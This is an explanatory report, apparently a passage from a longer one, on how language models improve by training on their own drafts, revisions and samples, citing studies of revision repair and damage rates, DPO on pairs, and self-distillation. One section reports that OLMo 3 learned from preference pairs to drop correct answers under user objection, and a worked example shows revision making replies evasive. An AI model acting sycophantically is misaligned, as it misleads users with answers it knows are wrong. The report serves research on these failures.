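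The limit depends on the teacher having trained on unlimited correct data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher trained on a finite set of noisy labels. In some cases, as the data grow, the student's error falls at the fastest rate any method can achieve, even though the teacher's error doesn't approach zero. This doesn't contradict Medvedev and colleagues, because such a teacher's error can come mostly from overfitted noise, which the student can filter out. But if the teacher already has the best possible settings, the student's error can't fall at a faster rate than the teacher's.

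## When a model's revisions are better than its drafts

In most of the experiments so far, the student differed from its teacher in size, features or pretraining. In revision fine-tuning, the two can be the same model. When the model writes a revision to serve as a label, it has a principle, its own draft and its own critique in its context, and writing the draft and critique first means it does more computation per label. If this makes the revisions better than the drafts, the student can improve on the drafts by learning to imitate the revisions, even if it corrects none of the errors in them.

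### Moving extra work into the direct answer

Suppose a model answers a question badly at first but well after criticising and rewriting its answer. The developer could run this procedure for every user, but that is slow and expensive. Alternatively, the developer could run it once on a set of training prompts and train the model to give the revised answers directly. Researchers call this amortisation, because the extra computation is done once, during training, instead of every time the model answers.

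Context distillation works the same way. A developer puts instructions, such as a page of rules on good conduct, in front of each question and collects the model's answers. The developer then trains the model to give the same answers without the instructions. Revision fine-tuning does this with a longer context, which differs for each question and which the model partly writes itself.

But the draft and critique are also intermediate steps in a computation, and a student that answers directly has to work without them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical results that training can't amortise serial computation, in which each step depends on the one before. Drafting, criticising and revising is serial in this sense. The paper's own method avoids this obstacle because it draws many answers in parallel and trains on the best.

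This matters more for a long calculation, where the critique may catch an error that the model can't avoid in a single pass, than for refusing to help a burglar, which takes little reasoning. But if the revision includes the corrected working, the student can learn to write that out too.

### Counting repairs and damage

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *d* the share of right drafts that revision damages, and *r* the share of wrong drafts that it repairs. Then

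revised accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Suppose 70% of the drafts are right and revision corrects 30% of the wrong ones. If it also makes 5% of the right ones wrong, accuracy rises to 66.5% + 9% = 75.5%. If it makes 15% of them wrong, accuracy falls to 59.5% + 9% = 68.5%, and the student would learn from labels that are worse than the drafts.

Revision breaks even when it damages as many answers as it repairs, so when

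*d* = *r*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

In this example, the limit is 12.9%. The same condition also sets a limit on draft accuracy, since revision helps only while *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is 85.7% with 30% repair and 5% damage. At these rates, a model whose drafts are 90% right would drop to 88.5%, because it has more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair.

If the rates stayed the same in every round, draft accuracy would rise from 70% to 75.5%, 79.1%, 81.4% and 82.9% over four rounds, and would approach 85.7% with further rounds. In practice the repair rate probably falls, because the easy errors get fixed first.

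Each rate is the share of drafts the critique flags as faulty, multiplied by the share of those that rewriting fixes or spoils. Suppose the critique flags 60% of the wrong drafts and rewriting fixes half of those, so *r* is 30%. Suppose it also flags 20% of the right drafts and rewriting spoils a quarter of those, so *d* is 5%. If it flags 60% of the right drafts instead, and rewriting still spoils a quarter of them, *d* is 15%. A rise in false alarms alone can therefore turn the gain in the first example into the loss in the second.

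The wording of the instructions affects this. Bai and colleagues asked the model in what ways the answer was harmful, which presupposes that it was. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes a prompt with an instruction to keep the original reasoning if the critique found no errors.

### The generation-verification gap

Why should a model be able to find fault with an answer that it has just written? The usual explanation is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity. A model answers each question many times, scores its own answers, and keeps those with high scores or gives them more weight. The generation-verification gap is

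gap = average quality after selection − average quality before selection.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and 40 of the answers are right. It approves 32 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 approved answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it had approved 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, the gap would be zero.

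Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from pretrained models of up to 72 billion parameters. On two mathematics tests, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasons before scoring an answer, but sometimes had a negative gap when they only labeled it correct or incorrect. For at least some scoring methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute.

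They also paired different models as writer and judge. A stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, since a strong writer's remaining errors are harder to spot. Models also rated their own answers generously, with 10 out of 10 the most common score for every model.

A positive gap suggests that self-revision could work but doesn't guarantee it. Selection only picks from answers the model has already written, whereas revision has to produce a better answer when the draft is wrong and can spoil a draft that was right.

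### Where judging is no easier than answering

Song and colleagues found several cases without a useful gap. The smallest models and Llama-2 7B gained nothing on mathematics with nearly all scoring methods, although they answered some questions correctly. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. A model needs the same fact to recognise the right answer to a trivia question as it needs to produce it.

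A particular model may be unable to check answers even when checking is much easier than solving, as it is in Sudoku. On 4-by-4 puzzles, selection raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from about 9% to 26%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that even for facts, there can be a temporary gap between recognising the right answer and producing it. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the facts. More training usually closed the gap. Training on unrelated facts opened it again, because the models lost the ability to produce a fact sooner than the ability to recognise it.

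This result seems to conflict with the one on trivia because the two studies tested different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes. Self-revision depends on the second task, which is harder. For example, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may well reject "Perth" and still approve "Sydney".

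Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Such a model could easily miss an outdated answer when critiquing a draft.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as sharpening, which means training a model to put more probability on answers it already rates highly. For a prompt *x*, a sharpened model gives approximately the answer

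*y*\* = the *y* with the highest *s*(*y* | *x*),

where *s* is a score that comes from the original model alone. The score could be a grade that the model gives when asked to judge the answer. The proofs use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer.

A model doesn't necessarily write its most probable answer, even if it picks the most probable word at each step. Suppose it begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways. The other 40% of the time, it writes the same sentence, which begins with "No". Picking the most probable first word leads to one of the "Yes" answers, each of which has a probability of 6%, while the "No" sentence has a probability of 40%. Finding the most probable answer can require a long search, and sharpening trains the model to give the result of that search directly.

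In the simplest version, the model writes *N* answers to each training prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring answer. Huang and colleagues prove that this produces a sharpened model if there are enough prompts and answers and the model being trained is flexible enough to represent the selected answers.

The number of answers needed depends on how likely the original model is to write the best one. Among 50 answers, one with a probability of 5% appears at least once 92% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.1% appears only 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues summarise this by the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

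1/(probability of the best answer).

If the best answer has a probability of 1/2 on half of the prompts and 1/1,000 on the rest, the coefficient is 501, and almost all of it comes from the hard prompts. In the worst case, the total number of samples needed by any method that only samples and scores answers grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. For some kinds of model, a method that deliberately explores unusual answers can need far fewer samples.

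The guarantee doesn't cover whether the highest-scoring answer is a good one. In the example above, the model favours "Yes" by 60 to 40, but sharpening makes it answer "No" because its "Yes" answers are spread over more wordings. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, sharpening makes it give that answer more consistently.

Huang and colleagues therefore had to test separately whether the scores track quality. They drew up to 50 answers per question from several models on mathematics, logic and science tests. Choosing the most probable answer was more accurate than choosing one at random for every combination of model and test. It didn't always beat generating a single answer by picking the most probable word at each step, and drawing more answers sometimes reduced accuracy. One reason was that short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so the selection favoured answers that skipped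 the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the selected answers preserved some of the gain in the four combinations they tried, which they picked because selection worked well there.

The same caution applies to Sun, Liang and colleagues' *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025). They assume that a gap between a model's ordinary answers and its selected ones drives improvement, so progress slows exponentially as the gap shrinks. Their curves fit the experiments well, but their measure of capability is how much probability the model gives to its answers, which can rise without the model being right more often.

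### Measured repair and damage

The most detailed recent figures on revision itself come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, 2026), which tested 29 open models on three sets of questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Each model answered, then reconsidered its answer without new evidence.

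Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In total, revision did harm in 39 of 82 cases. The table gives the rates for six of the models, along with the damage at which revision would have broken even:

| Model | Test | Right drafts | Repair | Damage | Break-even damage | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% | +1.7 |
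| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | – | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 12.4% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 20.1% | +11.2 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong drafts. The smaller one damaged nearly a fifth of its right drafts but still gained 25.5 points, because it repaired 381 wrong drafts and had only 230 right ones. Even damaging all 230 would have left a net gain. Phi-4-reasoning-plus damaged only one right draft in 40, but that was enough to cancel its repairs.

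The 25.5-point gain probably overstates how much reconsidering can help. A first score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic, so the second pass may have partly made up for a poor first one.

Revision caused some even larger changes on Corr2Cause, where one Qwen coding model's score rose from 56.1% to 83.7% and another's fell from 81.7% to 40.4%. A developer therefore can't assume that revision will help one model because it helped a similar one.

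Zhang also gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Instructions that pushed the model to change its answer increased damage to right answers more than repair of wrong ones. Critique prompts that presuppose a fault may carry the same risk, although yes-or-no questions are a severe test because any change to a right answer makes it wrong.

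One remedy is to predict from the first answer whether a revision will help, and to keep the draft if it won't. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% for drafts, 72.3% for revisions and 86.0% with such a predictor. On other tests, the predictor blocked most of the useful revisions. Building a predictor also requires questions with known answers. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that training and test questions were separate. Zhang could check only two of the 82 cases of drafts and revisions against individual answers, and the table's figures for Phi-4-reasoning-plus come from one of these.

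### Revising with a perfect critique

A revision can fail because the critique missed the problem or because the model couldn't fix it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by replacing the critique with a program that always reports every remaining fault. It tested 19 models on writing texts with an exact word count, with certain words in certain places, or with limits on sentences and vocabulary. Each model could revise its draft up to eight times.

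Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The best current models therefore make nearly full use of perfect feedback on such tasks, while many smaller models don't.

Better first drafts don't explain these differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others. Model size didn't reliably predict success either. Qwen3 32B deleted too many words when told to shorten a text and added too few when told to lengthen it. When models failed, they often repeated, word for word, a text they had already tried.

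Counting words is an unusual skill, and a low score on it is weak evidence of whether a model can make a reply kinder or more honest. But the experiment shows that an accurate critique is not enough for a high repair rate. In the earlier formula, even if the critic catches every wrong draft and raises no false alarms, the model repairs only the drafts it can rewrite correctly.

### Errors in a model's own words

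Models may also be worse at correcting errors that appear to be their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the text "The answer is 3" appears in one of the two places. The self-correction blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply)/(accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

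If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, since each model could correct many of the errors when they came from the user.

This figure doesn't apply directly to revision fine-tuning, because Tsui's models continued after the error without being asked to check it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so an explicit request for a critique may also remove much of it. Reasoning models, which are trained on long chains of thought with many corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

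Tsui also had to plant the errors. When the models' real mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The mistakes they caught are ones they could have corrected earlier but didn't. For the other 89% or more, the test doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that contain polished answers and almost no corrections. Training one model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Revision fine-tuning removes the drafts and critiques, so its data don't show the student how to correct an error either.

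### Correct answers and good conduct

All of these measurements use tasks with a checkable answer, whereas in Bai and colleagues' revision fine-tuning, the model judges its own conduct against a written principle. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual and computational gaps from aesthetic ones, where a model may recognise quality that it can't produce and nobody can measure the result objectively. Conduct is closest to the aesthetic kind, though a written principle gives the model a standard to apply.

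There is good reason to expect more repairs here than in arithmetic. Asking a model to recheck a wrong sum gives it no new information about the goal, because it was already aiming for the right answer. But when the helpful model explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi, it could have refused. The principle gives it information about what the developer wants, so the revision can be better than the draft even if the model is no better at judging than at writing.

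If revisions are better than drafts mainly because the model sees the principle when it revises, putting the principle before the original prompt should work almost as well. The critique would then add little, and fine-tuning on revisions would amount to ordinary context distillation. Comparing the two methods would show how much of the improvement comes from the principle and how much from critiquing and revising.

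Damage is harder to count because a revision can improve a reply in one respect and spoil it in another, for example by removing both a dangerous instruction and a useful warning. The formula still works if a fixed judge decides which replies are acceptable, but then the result depends on the judge. If the judge is the same model that wrote the critique, it may approve changes that resulted from its own mistakes.

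Whether revision improves conduct also depends on how many drafts are already acceptable. Suppose revision repairs 60% of unacceptable replies and damages 5% of acceptable ones. On hostile prompts, where perhaps 30% of drafts are acceptable, it raises the share to 70.5%. On ordinary requests, where 98% are acceptable, it lowers the share to 94.3%. Bai and colleagues left replies to ordinary requests unrevised, which by this arithmetic probably also kept the labels more accurate.

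## What training on a revision teaches

Even if revisions are better than drafts on average, some still contain errors that the critique missed, and those errors become training labels. These errors may do little harm if the student is the model that wrote the drafts. It already makes the same errors at the same rate, so training on them doesn't make them more frequent.

### The first step of training

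Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model's draft for a certain prompt is the answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that its revision is *y*. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to raise the average log-probability of the revisions. The first step follows the gradient, written ∇, which measures how quickly this average changes with each parameter:

first gradient = Σ *q*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*),

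where the sum covers all possible answers. For training on unrevised drafts, *p* replaces *q*. Since ∇log *p* equals ∇*p* divided by *p*, the sum is then

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to one, so their total can't change. On average, a model's own samples don't push it in any direction. Subtracting this zero from the first gradient gives

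first gradient = Σ (*q*(*y*) − *p*(*y*)) ∇log *p*(*y*).

An answer that is equally common among drafts and revisions drops out of the sum, whether it is right or wrong.

### Evasive and false answers

Suppose a model answers medical questions, and the critique prompt asks what could be harmful about each answer. The critique often flags plain advice, so the revision only recommends seeing a doctor. But the critique never flags a false claim such as "antibiotics cure colds."

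In the simplest model, each kind of answer has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. The gradient for each score is then *q* − *p*:

| Kind of answer | Drafts | Revisions | Gradient | Student after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 50% | −0.2 | 62.5% |
| Evasive | 20% | 40% | +0.2 | 26.6% |
| False | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10.9% |

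Half of the labels are bad, but the student learns only from the change between drafts and revisions, which is a shift toward evasive answers. The score of false answers stays the same, but they become slightly more common at first because good answers lose more probability than evasive ones gain. With more training, the student comes to give each kind of answer as often as it appears in the revisions, and false answers return to 10%.

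### When the errors stop cancelling out

The cancellation requires *p* to be the student's own distribution. If a different checkpoint wrote the drafts, the student's probabilities replace *p* in the formula. A student that makes false claims only 4% of the time will then learn to make more of them from labels that are 10% false. This could have happened in Bai and colleagues' experiment, where the student didn't write the drafts.

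Changing the sampling settings has a similar effect. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives a false answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, 69% of its drafts give the false answer. Training on these drafts makes the false answer more likely, even if the critique changes nothing.

The gradient from unchanged answers is also zero only on average. With one revision per prompt, a false label pushes the student towards always giving that answer. These pushes average out across many similar prompts, unless the student trains on a few examples so often that it memorises them.

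After the first step, the student's current probabilities replace *p*. If learning something else from the revisions reduces the student's rate of false claims to 7%, the labels will push the rate back towards 10%. The formula also treats each wording as a separate answer, so if a revision keeps a false claim but adds an apology, the student learns to add the apology.

### Training on pairs

In preference training, the student learns from two answers to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. As the student learns to prefer the chosen answer, that pair influences its training less.

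Suppose the revision is the chosen answer and the draft is the rejected one. From the DPO gradient, which D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, the first step is on average a constant times

Σ (*q*(*y*) − *p*(*y*)) ∇log *p*(*y*).

If the student wrote the drafts, this is the same direction as in fine-tuning on the revisions alone. The two differ when another checkpoint wrote the drafts, because training on pairs still subtracts the actual drafts. False answers that make up 10% of both drafts and revisions then cancel out, even if the student rarely gives them.

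The two methods also differ after the first step. Fine-tuning on revisions stops when the student matches them, at 40% evasive answers in the example, but training on pairs has no such stopping point. In its simplest form, where every pair keeps its full influence, each step changes the scores by the same amount, and after ten steps 88% of the student's answers would be evasive. DPO slows this down but can still make the student much more evasive than the revisions.

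### Learning from two weak models

Going beyond the training examples can be useful if the revision is a real improvement on the original answer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even though imitating the better answer would make the model worse.

The first test of this used a feature that could be counted, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two headings over three lowered the average to 1.1.

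For their main test, they used the checkpoint of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter assistant, from just before its preference training. The original developers had collected answers from many strong models and had GPT-4o choose between them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these with answers from two small models and always chose the larger one's answer. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, with each small model's own score in brackets:

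| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The averages make the small models look weaker than they were on some tasks. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the student only 31.2, so part of the gain may have come from a better teacher. The evidence is clearer on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, where the student's score rose from 76.0 to 81.5 with chosen answers from Llama 3B, which itself scored 75.7.

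Training on the chosen answers alone was much less successful. In a separate test with answers from older, weaker models, training only on the chosen answers lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. For the Tülu student, fine-tuning on answers from a Qwen model helped only if that model was stronger than the student.

The experiment closest to self-revision trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers, generated by picking the most probable word at each step. Fine-tuning on these answers lowered the model's average score from 63.9 to 62.7. Training it instead to prefer them over Llama 3.2 3B's answers raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the average to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the reversed result supports the idea that the direction of the difference between the answers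 matters.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that direction mattered less in mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of answers from a smaller Nemotron model. The 8B model's accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Not all of the gain can therefore come from preferring correct results, though the two answers may still have differed in the quality of their reasoning.

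### Why the difference can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. They represent the correct rule, the student and the two teachers as directions in space. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle from the correct rule, and falls from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, so their directions are 36°, 54° and 72° away from the correct direction. The stronger teacher's direction is then 0.59 times the correct direction plus 0.81 times an error, and the weaker teacher's is 0.31 times the correct direction plus 0.95 times an error. Training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. This difference has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 in the correct direction, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

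The difference also contains the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to the student's own, so a short move adds little to its total error. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

However, the improvement can be tiny. If all the errors are perpendicular to one another, the best amount of training raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%, and training slightly more than twice that amount removes the gain. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, they mostly cancel out, and the student could reach about 87%. A draft and its revision probably share many errors, so their errors should cancel out more than those of unrelated teachers.

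The theory also assumes that the chosen teacher is better overall. In Geng and colleagues' experiments with larger Qwen models, a better teacher wasn't always enough. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. They suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both answers in each pair, and that both were much better than what the student could write.

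### Pairs can teach unwanted habits

The medical example has a real counterpart in OLMo 3, an open model. Its developers created half of its preference pairs by choosing Qwen3-32B's answer over Qwen3-0.6B's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 7B version answered a factual question correctly but switched to a wrong answer after an objection. It did so 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

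Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. But Blank and colleagues found no example of this behaviour in the training pairs, and only 4% of the pairs contained a multi-turn conversation. A student trained on the Qwen pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected answers were swapped. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone caused less than half the increase that DPO did.

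Removing bad examples wouldn't have prevented this, because no single pair showed the habit. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs they had identified as likely causes, with little effect. The same could happen with self-revisions if a critique prompt makes every reply slightly more deferential, even when each revision looks harmless.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that when the same two writers produce every pair of answers, superficial differences between them help predict which answer is preferred. If 40% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones contain bullet points, a student that relies only on bullet points can pick the chosen answer 60% of the time. More data doesn't remove this advantage. In one of their datasets, formatting alone separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly.

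Curci and colleagues' students also gained much less from single pairs of models than Geng and colleagues' students did. OLMo 2 1B improved by 4.8 points with judged answers from many models but lost 0.1 points on average with single pairs. They used different students and mostly different writers from Geng and colleagues, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Three of four students had a higher average with nine writers and no judge than with single pairs. Self-revision always has the problem of a fixed pair, because all the drafts come from one procedure and all the revisions come from another.

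### Critiques from a weaker model

A critique can also suggest how to change an answer without providing a label. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. If the critic points out only that a condition is missing, the strong model can work out the correction itself.

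On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%. With critiques from the smaller model, the larger one solved 75%, a gain of only two problems. The gain was larger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where Phi-4-14B's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with critiques from a model about a quarter of its size.

Some of that gain probably came from having a second attempt. In another test on IFEval, Phi-4 had 16 attempts at each task. Without revision, it succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks. With critiques chosen because they had corrected a wrong answer, it succeeded on 90.9%. With critiques chosen, where possible, because they had made a right answer wrong, it still succeeded on 88.0%. The quality of the critique mattered more on difficult science questions, where the corresponding figures were 83.8%, 92.4% and 83.3%.

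Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critic. At each word of its original answer, they trained it to give the same next-word probabilities without the critique as it gave with the critique in its context. If the critique doesn't change the probabilities at a false statement or the words around it, the gradient there is exactly zero, even with a single sample.

Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, so they had to know the right answers even though the critic didn't.

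### What the draft adds

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of its own drafts and minimal revisions. GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, wrote the revisions, so this wasn't self-revision. In one pair, the draft gave the number of Paris restaurants in a table as two instead of three, and the revision corrected the number but kept most of the text. On average, 43% of the distinct tokens in a pair appeared in both answers, compared with 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch. With 32,000 such pairs and a modified version of DPO, the model gained 7.65 points on a difficult benchmark, its best result with any of their datasets.

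Training on pairs of drafts and revisions can concentrate on the correction, because the text they share largely cancels out within each pair. A revision alone doesn't show which parts the critique changed. Suppose false claims appear in 10% of drafts and critiques reduce this to 6% of revisions. Fine-tuning on the revisions would bring the student's rate to 6%, while training on pairs could lower it further. In the medical example, training on pairs similarly amplified a change, raising evasion above 40%.

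The student can't learn from either method that antibiotics don't cure colds if every critique misses that error. The draft also doesn't help the student distinguish an improvement from a new fault. In the medical example, the pairs would mark the evasive revision as the better answer.

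## Experiments on models trained on their own outputs

Training a model on its own unchanged replies, sampled at its ordinary settings, should on average have no effect. Experimenters have therefore variously changed how the model samples replies, had it select or revise them, or checked them against correct answers before training. The more outside information enters the training, the less a gain shows about what the model could have done on its own.

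### Training on unchecked samples

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) tried the version of training a model on its own outputs that uses the least outside information. They had Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, write one solution to each of about 10,000 competition programming problems. They discarded empty replies and one-line stubs but didn't run any of the programs, and then fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions.

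On LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 competition problems from early 2025, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On 374 slightly older problems, it rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points on the newer set.

This was possible because Zhang and colleagues changed the model's ordinary settings when it wrote its solutions. They raised the temperature to 1.6, which makes improbable tokens more likely. They also limited the model's choice at each step to the 20 most probable tokens, and then to the top few of these that together made up at least 80% of the probability.

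These settings have different effects at different points in a program. After "if n ==", usually only one value is right. If the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100 wrong ones, samples drawn at the settings above contain the right token 97% of the time. At the start of a function, a loop, a recursive call and a new list may all be sensible. If these have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, and 100 wrong tokens share the remaining 10% evenly, the three good options appear in the samples 40%, 34% and 26% of the time, and the wrong ones never appear. A student that learns from such samples makes fewer mistakes where only one token is right and still produces a variety of approaches where several would work.

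To test whether better sampling settings could match the gains from training, Zhang and colleagues varied the original model's temperature while keeping the recommended cut-offs. Its accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. They explain that a single temperature applies to the whole program. Lowering it prevents slips but makes the model try the same approach every time, while raising it varies the approach but allows more slips. Training changes the token probabilities by different amounts at different points in the program. After training, a higher temperature let the model choose among several plausible tokens, whereas the original model usually still had only one choice.

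The results on hard problems fit this explanation. After training, the model solved 33.6% of them on the first attempt, up from 18.3%, and 54.1% at least once in five attempts, up from 31.1%. Sharpening alone would not produce this pattern, because a model that usually repeats its most likely answer gains little from extra attempts.

The comparison with tuned sampling also helps estimate how accurate the labels were. Zhang and colleagues generated the training samples with the cut-offs recommended for this model. If the temperatures they tried in that comparison went as high as 1.6, samples drawn with the training settings would solve at most 43.5% of the test problems. The student would then be about 12 points more accurate than its labels, and also more accurate than its teacher at the teacher's best setting. Nobody scored the training samples directly, but this is unusually good evidence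 of a student outperforming its labels without any outside check.

Some of the figures probably overstate the gains. Zhang and colleagues searched for good settings on LiveCodeBench v6, so the 8.5-point gain on the older problems may be a safer estimate than the 12.9-point gain. They tested the original GPT-OSS-20B without cut-offs and the trained version with them, so part of its 5.3-point gain may come from the sampling. Training on programming alone also hurt the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 4.7% to 0.3%. The two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models stayed roughly level on other subjects.

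### Learning from gibberish

In another test, Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 2 and removed the cut-offs. About 62% of the samples then contained no usable code, and many of the others turned into a jumble of languages partway through. At most about 38% of the labels could have been correct, yet the student trained on them solved 48.1% of the test problems.

The theory of random noise explains part of this. Gibberish differs from one sample to the next, so it averages out, while the sensible parts of the programs reinforce one another. But averaging should only bring the student back to the original model's level, and the student scored 48.1%, which is 4.6 points above the original's best score at any temperature.

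Zhang and colleagues' theory makes this extra gain harder to explain. Without cut-offs, a student that matched its training samples perfectly would behave like the original model at twice the temperature, so better sampling settings could replace the training. Unless the search missed the original model's best temperature, the student must have learned something other than an exact copy of the sampling probabilities. The 48.1% is also the best result among many combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, though several neighbouring combinations came within one or two points.

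### When unchecked samples do harm

A month later, Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, reported that training on a model's own unfiltered solutions can make it worse. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on mathematics, science and programming questions, without using any reference answers. In one version, they trained it on its unchecked solutions. In another, they kept only solutions that the model itself approved:

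| Test | Before training | Unchecked solutions | Self-approved solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
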